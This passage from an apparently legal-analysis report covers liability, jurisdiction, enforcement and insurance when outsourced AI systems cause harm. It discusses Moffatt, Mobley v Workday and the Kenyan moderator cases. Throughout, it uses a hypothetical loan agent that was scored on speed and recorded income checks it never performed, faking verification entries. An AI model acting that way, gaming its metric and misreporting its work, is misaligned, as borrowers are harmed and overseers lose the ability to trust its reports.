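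The most sensible test for separating products from services is whether the client uses the software or buys a result. If the hospital's computers send patient data to the agent and receive doses automatically, the arrangement is hard to distinguish from ordinary cloud software, and a court should treat it as a product. If the vendor's doctors use the agent as one tool among several and sign a report, the hospital has bought a service. A vendor agent that works through files on its own and returns a spreadsheet falls between the two, and only the Court of Justice can decide how to classify it.

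This uncertainty gives offshore vendors a reason to sell results instead of access. The ban on contracting out of liability doesn't prevent that, because the vendor is arranging its business so that liability may never arise, rather than excluding it in a contract.

The result can be a product, though. If the vendor's AI writes control software for an infusion pump, the vendor has supplied software, and the pump's manufacturer is liable for the finished pump regardless of who or what wrote the code.

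### Borrowers who lost only money

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes property used only for business, and under its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. A borrower with an unaffordable loan has suffered pure economic loss, so they usually can't claim under the directive. Neither can the bank, because only natural persons can claim. But injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a borrower who became seriously depressed under the debt could try to claim. They would have to show that the agent was unsafe and that the loan caused the illness.

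Lending law is more useful. Since 2016, German law has given consumers remedies if a lender fails to check properly whether they can repay. The interest rate falls to a market rate for safe bonds, and the borrower can leave the loan without a penalty. On a balance of €20,000, a fall from 9% to 3% saves the borrower €1,200 a year. The lender also can't claim for missed payments if a proper check would have revealed the reason for them and stopped the loan. The borrower doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or explain what the agent did.

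The rate reduction doesn't apply if the bank could lawfully have made the loan after a proper check. Many of the borrowers whose checks were faked will have been able to afford their loans. The bank will have to redo the checks with old payslips to find out who is entitled to the reduction, which is one reason re-checking costs so much.

A borrower with further losses can claim damages from the bank for breach of contract. German law presumes that a party that breaks a contract was at fault, so the bank would have to prove it wasn't. The borrower still has to show a loss, and the loan itself doesn't count because the borrower received the money. Interest, fees and the cost of selling a car in a hurry might count. The borrower may also have a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR if the false entry in the file caused the damage.

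Few people would sue over €2,000. Germany therefore lets consumer associations seek payment for a group if at least 50 consumers may be affected, and the 500 customers in the earlier example would be enough.

### Whether the bank answers for its vendor

The bank might say that the vendor, an independent company, faked the checks. In many countries, a company that hires an independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's negligence. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule to Barclays in 2020. Barclays had sent job applicants to a self-employed doctor for medical examinations, and he allegedly assaulted some of them. The court held that Barclays was not vicariously liable because he was in business for himself.

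The exceptions are significant. A client is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor. A bank that never sampled the vendor's files would struggle to deny that it had been careless. Some duties also can't be delegated. In 2013 the same court held that a school could owe its pupils such a duty during swimming lessons run by a contractor, because the school had taken them into its care. American courts apply similar exceptions, including one for inherently dangerous work.

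German contract law goes further and makes a company liable for the fault of anyone it uses to perform its obligations to a customer, including an independent firm. The AI loan agent can't legally be at fault, but the vendor's engineers can be, for scoring it on speed. Borrowers who have a contract with the bank can therefore hold it responsible for the vendor's mistakes. Their claim against the vendor is much weaker, because German tort law rarely compensates for pure economic loss caused by negligence.

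### Terms that leave the loss with the customer

The bank's contract with the vendor can't bind borrowers, but the terms the borrowers accept can. American banks have recently used their customer terms to deal with AI agents that customers bring themselves, such as Meta's Muse, rather than agents that the bank runs.

*'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank would block outside agents from customer accounts. According to ActuIA, the bank also warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login would bear the losses. The bank's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), in the version of 18 March, predates that warning but is already fairly broad. Customers accept the terms for themselves and when they let "any other person(s) or entity(ies)" use the service on their behalf. An AI agent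 is probably neither, although the company that operates it is an entity. The agreement also makes the bank's records of a customer's instructions conclusive unless they contain a manifest error.

*Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026) lists six other banks that have followed, including Citi and Wells Fargo, based on a TechCrunch report. Citi may treat a theft as an authorised payment if the customer's agent exposed the login. Wells Fargo tells customers to keep written proof that they have withdrawn an agent's access.

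The proof matters because of a federal rule, Regulation E, which limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to whoever made it, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that party's transfers. Consumers can't sign away their rights under the law behind the rule, so the banks have to argue that transfers by an agent were authorised. That argument is plausible when the agent itself buys the wrong thing. It is much weaker when a thief steals the login from the agent, because the customer never gave it to the thief. No court has settled the point. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators are examining the banks' policies.

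The German bank could not use such terms to make borrowers bear the loss its loan agent caused. The borrowers didn't choose the agent or give it access to anything. German law also voids standard terms that exclude a company's liability for gross negligence or that make consumers prove facts within the company's area of responsibility.

### Companies that blame the AI

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the journey, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812, including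 interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it helps victims of outsourced AI because Moffatt never had to find out who had built the chatbot. It would help the bank's borrowers less, because the chatbot made its false statement directly to Moffatt, who relied on it, whereas the loan agent wrote its false entries in files that only the bank's staff read.

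California has gone further. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a Californian case, the loan vendor couldn't say that the agent skipped the checks on its own. It could still argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable, that it didn't cause the loss or that another company was partly to blame. AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, so the victim still has to prove every element of an existing one.

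### Suing the vendor as the client's agent

A victim may prefer to sue the vendor, particularly if it serves hundreds of clients. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US test of such a claim. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, it was plausible that employers had delegated the traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation mattered, since a company that sells a spreadsheet doesn't become an employer's agent when the employer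 sorts applicants with it.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join the age claim as a group. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court rejected Workday's objection that the effects might vary between employers, because using the recommendation system was itself a common policy.

A June 2026 ruling matters most for work that crosses borders. Many of the plaintiffs neither live in California nor applied for jobs there, but they alleged that Workday designs, trains and runs its tools at its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that the court let them rely on California's employment law and held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under it, even if the employer would not be. The judge had called Workday's resistance to this odd. Law360's *Workday Position In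 AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge thought Workday's argument would expose it to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse a class action that could include millions of applicants and to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data don't include it. It also says that 112 employers had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both. That comparison weakens the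 applicants' statements as evidence, but it doesn't show that the software is harmless, since people who complain of rejection will describe rejection whether or not the employer used the feature. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday also disputes the legal basis of the age claim. According to HR Dive, it argued in January that federal law protects job applicants only from intentional age discrimination, not from neutral practices that harm older people more. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that reading.

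The agent theory would fit the loan vendor well if its agent rejected applicants without a bank employee's involvement. It fits less well if loan officers actually make the decisions, which gives a vendor another reason to ask for human review. The theory also covers only discrimination, so it would not help borrowers whose incomes nobody checked, whatever their background.

### The withdrawn AI liability directive

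In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help people who sue over a company's fault. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Unlike the product liability rules, it could have applied to discrimination and financial loss where national law compensates for them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

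On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president clashed in the European Parliament over the withdrawal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wants the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which aren't yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation.

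Both sides miss part of the problem. If a defect in an AI system injures someone, the new product liability rules already make its manufacturer liable. The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, though Kokalari is right that Europe has many rules for AI. People who lose money or face discrimination have the weakest claims, along with those who can't prove which company was careless. The old proposal would have helped with proof, but it would not have given the bank's borrowers a new claim against the vendor, because it left each country to decide which losses could be compensated. To help those borrowers, a new act would have to address financial loss directly.

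### Routes to compensation

| Route | Who can be sued | For what loss | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Manufacturer, component maker, importer, authorised representative; others as a fallback | Injury, property, private data | Defect, damage and the link between them, with presumptions to help |
| German consumer lending law | Lender | Excess interest, exit penalties, claims for missed payments | That the lender didn't check properly |
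| Contract with the client | Client, including for its vendor's fault under German law | Financial loss and injury | Breach, loss and the link between them |
| Negligence | Any careless company; a client for its contractor only in exceptional cases | Injury and property; financial loss rarely | Duty, carelessness, loss and the link between them |
| Negligent misstatement, as in *Moffatt* | Company whose AI gave the information | Money lost by relying on it | False statement, carelessness and reliance |
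| US employment discrimination, as in *Mobley* | Employer, and perhaps a vendor acting as its agent | Lost pay and opportunities | Discriminatory effect or intent, and the vendor's delegated role |
| Article 82 GDPR | Controller or processor | Financial loss and distress | Infringement, damage and the link between them |

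## Suing, enforcing and insuring across borders

A claimant who wins against a company abroad may still have to find a court that will make the company pay. Before suing, lawyers therefore need to know which court or tribunal can decide the claim, which country's law it will apply, and where the winner can enforce the result. Each of these may involve a different country. For example, a tribunal in Singapore could apply English law to the German bank's claim against its vendor, and the bank might then have to collect the money in Bengaluru.

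### Which court and which law

EU courts generally respect a contract clause that names the court for disputes. Without such a clause, a claimant can normally sue an EU company in the company's home country. For a company from outside the EU, each member state's own rules decide when its courts can hear the claim. German rules let a victim sue in Germany if the wrongful act took effect there, so the patient injured by the dosing agent could sue the Indian vendor in Germany.

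The court then has to decide which country's law applies. For contracts, EU courts follow the Rome I Regulation, which lets the parties choose. If they don't, the law of the service provider's country normally applies, so a bank suing an Indian provider in Frankfurt could have to argue its case under Indian law. If a company directs its business to a consumer's home country, a choice of law can't take away the mandatory protections the consumer has there.

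Under the Rome II Regulation, which covers most harm to outsiders, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the mistake was made. For defective products, they look first to the law of the country where the victim lives, provided the product was marketed there. A German court would therefore probably apply German law to the patient's claim, even though engineers in Bengaluru scored the agent on speed. Purely financial losses are harder to locate. The regulation excludes privacy violations, so national rules fill any gaps that the GDPR leaves.

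Rome II lets companies agree in advance on the law for claims outside the contract, such as negligence, if they negotiate the term freely. The bank should agree on such a term, or it may have to argue its contract claim under one law and its negligence claim under another. Indian and Californian courts don't follow Rome I or Rome II, so they could apply a different law to the same claim.

### Taking a judgment to India

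A German judgment is enforceable almost automatically in other EU countries. Outside the EU, the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention may help with enforcement. HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019*, the status table kept by the organisation behind the treaty, lists every EU country except Denmark, along with Ukraine, Uruguay, the United Kingdom (since July 2025), and Albania, Montenegro and Andorra (since 2026). HCCH's *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions* (2026) announced the latest ratification, by Kosovo on 30 November 2026. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, and India is not a party.

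An older Hague convention covers judgments from a court that the parties chose as the only one for their disputes. HSF Kramer (2025) notes that the 2019 convention covers many judgments where the contract named no court, or named one without excluding others. The law firm Stephens Scown points out that the 2019 convention excludes insolvency, defamation and privacy, among other matters, and applies only if the lawsuit began after it took effect in both countries. If the bank's vendor were in Manchester, a Frankfurt judgment would probably be enforceable there under the 2019 convention. India has joined neither convention, so enforcement against a vendor in Bengaluru would depend on Indian law.

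India treats judgments differently according to where they come from:

| Decision against the vendor | What the bank must do in India |
|---|---|
| English High Court judgment | Ask a district court to execute it like an Indian one |
| German or US judgment | Start a new lawsuit based on the judgment, normally within three years |
| Arbitral award from London, Frankfurt or New York | Ask a High Court to enforce it |

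The bank would therefore find it easier to enforce a London judgment in India than one from its own city. Indian courts can still refuse to enforce an English judgment if the English court lacked jurisdiction, denied a fair hearing, or never decided the merits. The last ground could apply if the bank wins because the vendor didn't appear, so the bank should still present its evidence and ask for a reasoned judgment.

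Indian courts don't collect foreign fines, so a German authority that fined the vendor under the AI Act would need to find the vendor's money in Europe. Private claimants should look there first too, because a German court can order the vendor's German clients to pay a creditor what they owe the vendor. The bank alone owes it about €670,000 a month. The injured patient could collect from the hospital's payments in the same way, without going to India.

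### Why outsourcing contracts choose arbitration

In arbitration, the parties appoint private decision-makers and agree to accept their award. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with few exceptions. India is a member but enforces only commercial awards from countries that its government has listed, including the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States and Singapore.

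An Indian court may refuse to enforce an award if, for example, the vendor had no proper notice, the arbitrators decided something outside the agreement, or enforcement would violate India's public policy. India's Supreme Court confirmed in *Vijay Karia v Prysmian* (2020) that the grounds for refusal are narrow. The court cannot reconsider whether the loan agent was defective, so the bank doesn't have to prove its case again. This is the main reason to prefer arbitration to a German court, although the vendor can still spend years contesting enforcement. The parties can also choose arbitrators who understand software. Indian courts can freeze assets or protect evidence for an arbitration held abroad, unless the parties have excluded this.

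Arbitration disadvantages everyone who didn't sign the agreement. The bank usually can't bring the US developer or the Kenyan graders into the case unless they consent. Borrowers can't take part, and may never learn that it happened. If the arbitrators find that the vendor's managers knew about the faked income checks in March, that finding would help the vendor's other clients, who may be running an agent with the same speed score, and any borrower suing the bank. But if the award is confidential, each of them has to uncover the facts again. Judges and lawyers also get no precedent, which is one reason there is so little settled practice on what a careful AI vendor does.

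The companies could keep arbitration and reduce this drawback. Their agreement could allow either side to give the findings to supervisors, affected customers and others who run the same system. The vendor and its suppliers could also agree in advance to a single arbitration for the whole chain. A vendor worried about its reputation will resist sharing the findings, and a large model developer will probably refuse to join a single arbitration.

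### The moderators who sued in Kenya

Foreign clients can also be sued in the country where their contractors work. Daniel Motaung, a South African, reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing firm that also labels data. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. His allegations included human trafficking, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support (Nothias, 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023, after Meta decided to close the moderation hub Sama ran. They alleged unfair dismissal and said Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

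Meta replied that it was an American and Irish business that didn't trade in Kenya, and that Sama was the employer. The labour court refused to drop Meta from either case, but Motaung did not get permission to serve court papers on the company in the United States and Ireland until January 2024, twenty months after he sued. In the second case, according to Nothias, a judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's software.

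The trial court may reject that description of Meta. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals, but it held that a court could decide whether Meta had employed the moderators, or was doing virtual business in Kenya, only after a full hearing (*Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, Kenya Law, 2024). Mwananchi reported that Meta then turned to the Supreme Court, and that the labour court refused to pause the case in the meantime.

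The two cases now proceed together. In April 2026 the labour court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim and ordered a Meta director and several people who had given statements for Sama to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The parties were then waiting for a hearing date. The dispute was still open in mid-November, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the campaign group The Oversight Lab had called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

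Reports differ on the size of the claim. Mwananchi puts it at 25.9 billion shillings (about $200 million), while AP reported $1.6 billion. The larger figure may come from a separate hate speech case, which Nothias says includes a demand for a restitution fund of 1.6 billion. Another 30 former moderators want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

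The hate speech case could matter more for AI companies. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, none of them suing as Sama's workers, allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified incitement during the war in Tigray. Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts, but Kenya's High Court kept the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they sued (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Sama was doing the work there, so outsourced work helped bring Facebook into a Kenyan court over harm its product allegedly caused in Ethiopia.

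### What this means for labelling and grading

Data labelling often goes through the same firms as content moderation. *Kenya*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, describes how Meta outsources both. In March 2026 The Oversight Lab asked Kenya's data protection authority to investigate Meta's camera glasses (BAKE, *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*, 2026). Sama's labellers had reportedly seen private recordings, including bathroom visits and bank card details.

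The loan desk's graders use the Indian vendor's screens and follow its grading guide. If they sued over their treatment, a Kenyan court would therefore have more reason to look at the vendor than at the bank, unless the bank dictated how they worked. Borrowers gain little from the moderators' case, which concerns duties to workers. The hate speech ruling might help victims of an AI system sue its developer where the grading took place, but this would extend the ruling well beyond its facts, since Facebook has millions of users in Kenya and the loan agent has none.

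Kenyan law may also change. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would make outsourcing firms liable for their employees' claims and stop them from arguing that someone else benefited from the work. The clause, as quoted by Tech in Africa, does not expressly release the client, but a client could cite it as evidence that Parliament meant the contractor to pay. In *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, Kipruto (2026) reports two labour leaders' claim, made in a July radio interview, that the bill shields multinational technology firms. The bill was then at its second reading in the National Assembly. In *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) found that Meta's contractor had taken its problem with the lawsuits to Kenya's president.

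A claim against the contractor alone could be worth much less. Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi in April 2026 after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta could pay a judgment, but Kenya is not in the Hague Judgments Convention, so the moderators might have to ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment under state law. Meta could repeat its objection to Kenyan jurisdiction there.

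### When the company that owes the money can't pay

The loan bank may face a similar problem if it signed with the vendor's German subsidiary. It could easily sue the subsidiary, but might find that it owns little more than laptops and an office lease. Courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts unless the parent has promised to.

A parent guarantee fills that gap up to the liability cap, though the parent can usually dispute the same facts as the subsidiary. The guarantee should contain its own arbitration clause. Without one, the bank may win against the subsidiary in arbitration and then need a separate court judgment against the parent, which would be harder to enforce in India.

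A guarantee from a European bank is stronger if it is payable on demand. The loan bank then receives the money before arguing about the breach, without having to enforce anything in Bengaluru. The vendor pays a fee for this and uses up some of its credit. At an assumed fee of 1.5%, a €4 million guarantee would cost €60,000 a year.

Retained fees are simpler. If the bank holds back 10% of each monthly payment for a year, it will hold €0.8 million. The contract should let the bank deduct what the vendor owes it from this money, and the bank should do so as soon as it can. Once a company enters India's corporate insolvency process, creditors have only limited rights to set off debts, as the Supreme Court held in *Bharti Airtel v Vijaykumar Iyer* in 2024.

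Insolvency also stops lawsuits, arbitrations and enforcement against the vendor in India. The bank has to file a claim with the person running the process, and if it misses the deadline, a rescue plan may wipe out its claim. In a liquidation, the claim ranks behind those of secured lenders and workers. The freeze does not protect guarantors, so a solvent parent company or another bank that guaranteed the vendor's obligations still has to pay.

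### What ordinary policies cover

Insurance can supply money that the vendor doesn't have, but different policies cover different harm.

Professional liability insurance is the closest fit for the loan desk's failure, because it covers clients' claims over careless work. But it often excludes liability that exists only because of a contract. If the vendor promised that its agent would never record an income check without opening a document, the bank could win by showing one false entry, and the insurer could refuse to pay because nobody had been careless. The strictest promises in a contract may therefore be the least insured. Insurers also exclude dishonesty, so if a manager knew of the faked checks and said nothing, the vendor could lose both its liability cap and its insurance.

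These policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened, and require prompt notice. If the vendor changes insurers after discovering the faked checks but before telling anyone, both insurers may refuse to pay. The policy limit is often a total for all claims in the year. If the vendor has €10 million of cover and runs the same agent for ten lenders, ten equal claims would leave at most €1 million for each.

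Cyber insurance mainly covers hacking, data breaches and network failures, so it probably wouldn't cover losses caused by an agent that skipped checks on a secure server. General liability insurance covers injury and property damage, so it is irrelevant to most borrowers. It could cover a claim by the patient whom the dosing agent harmed, if the policy doesn't exclude professional services.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

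In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced exclusions for generative AI in the standard forms that many American insurers use for general liability. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to policies for products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so a company's cover depends on its own policy. An exclusion could leave the US developer without general liability cover for the patient's claim. The German bank's policies may use quite different wording.

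Those forms don't apply to professional policies, but insurers can write their own exclusions. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for professional and directors' liability that applies to almost any use of AI. A vendor whose policy contains that exclusion might have no cover for its main business.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover for underperforming AI in 2025, and AIUC, an American start-up, insures agents that it has tested and audited against its own standard. By early 2026 Armilla advertised cover of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million.

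A performance policy needs a measure of failure, and a 99% accuracy threshold would miss rare invented checks, just as it would in the outsourcing contract. The insurer will also have assessed one version of the agent, but the vendor retunes it every month. The bank should ask whether each retuning needs the insurer's approval, and what happens if the vendor forgets to request it.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one flawed model can harm all its customers at once. Car insurance works because drivers mostly crash independently of one another. Insurers may respond with low policy limits, or with a cap on total payouts for one model's failure. Testing before they sell cover could still help, because an insurer that stands to lose €10 million has more reason to look for faked checks than a developer whose liability stops at €0.6 million.

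### What a policy would change at the loan desk

In the earlier example of a €30 million loss, the vendor owes the bank at most €12 million. If the vendor has €10 million of professional cover after paying the first €1 million itself, its share falls from €11.2 million to €1.2 million, provided it is solvent and the insurer pays. The bank still bears €18 million, because the insurer covers only what the vendor legally owes.

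The policy matters to the bank when the vendor can't pay. The table assumes that unsecured creditors of an insolvent vendor receive 5% of what it still owes them:

| Situation | Bank recovers | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent vendor, insured or not | €12 million | €18 million |
| Insolvent vendor, no security or insurance | €0.6 million | €29.4 million |
| Insolvent vendor, €0.8 million in retained fees | €1.4 million | €28.6 million |
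| Insolvent vendor, €4 million bank guarantee | €4.4 million | €25.6 million |
| Insolvent vendor, policy pays its full limit | €10.1 million | €19.9 million |
| Insolvent subsidiary, solvent parent's guarantee | €12 million | €18 million |
| Solvent vendor, plus the bank's own €10 million policy | €22 million | €8 million |

An AI exclusion in the vendor's policy would move the bank from the fifth row to the second and cost it €9.5 million. Late notice to the insurer might do the same. The fifth row also assumes that the insurance money reaches the bank instead of the vendor's other creditors. German and English law give claimants rights to that money when the insured company is insolvent, but the bank shouldn't rely on an equivalent rule in India and should have the policy name it as the recipient.

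The measure in the last row is the only one that reduces the loss above the cap, and the hardest to buy. Two thirds of the €30 million is bad loans, which an insurer may regard as an ordinary risk of lending. If the bank's own policy excluded bad loans and fines, it could cover at most the €8 million spent on customers and repairs, and less if the vendor had already reimbursed some of that. Before relying on any policy, the bank should send the insurer a written description of the faked income checks and ask whether it would pay.
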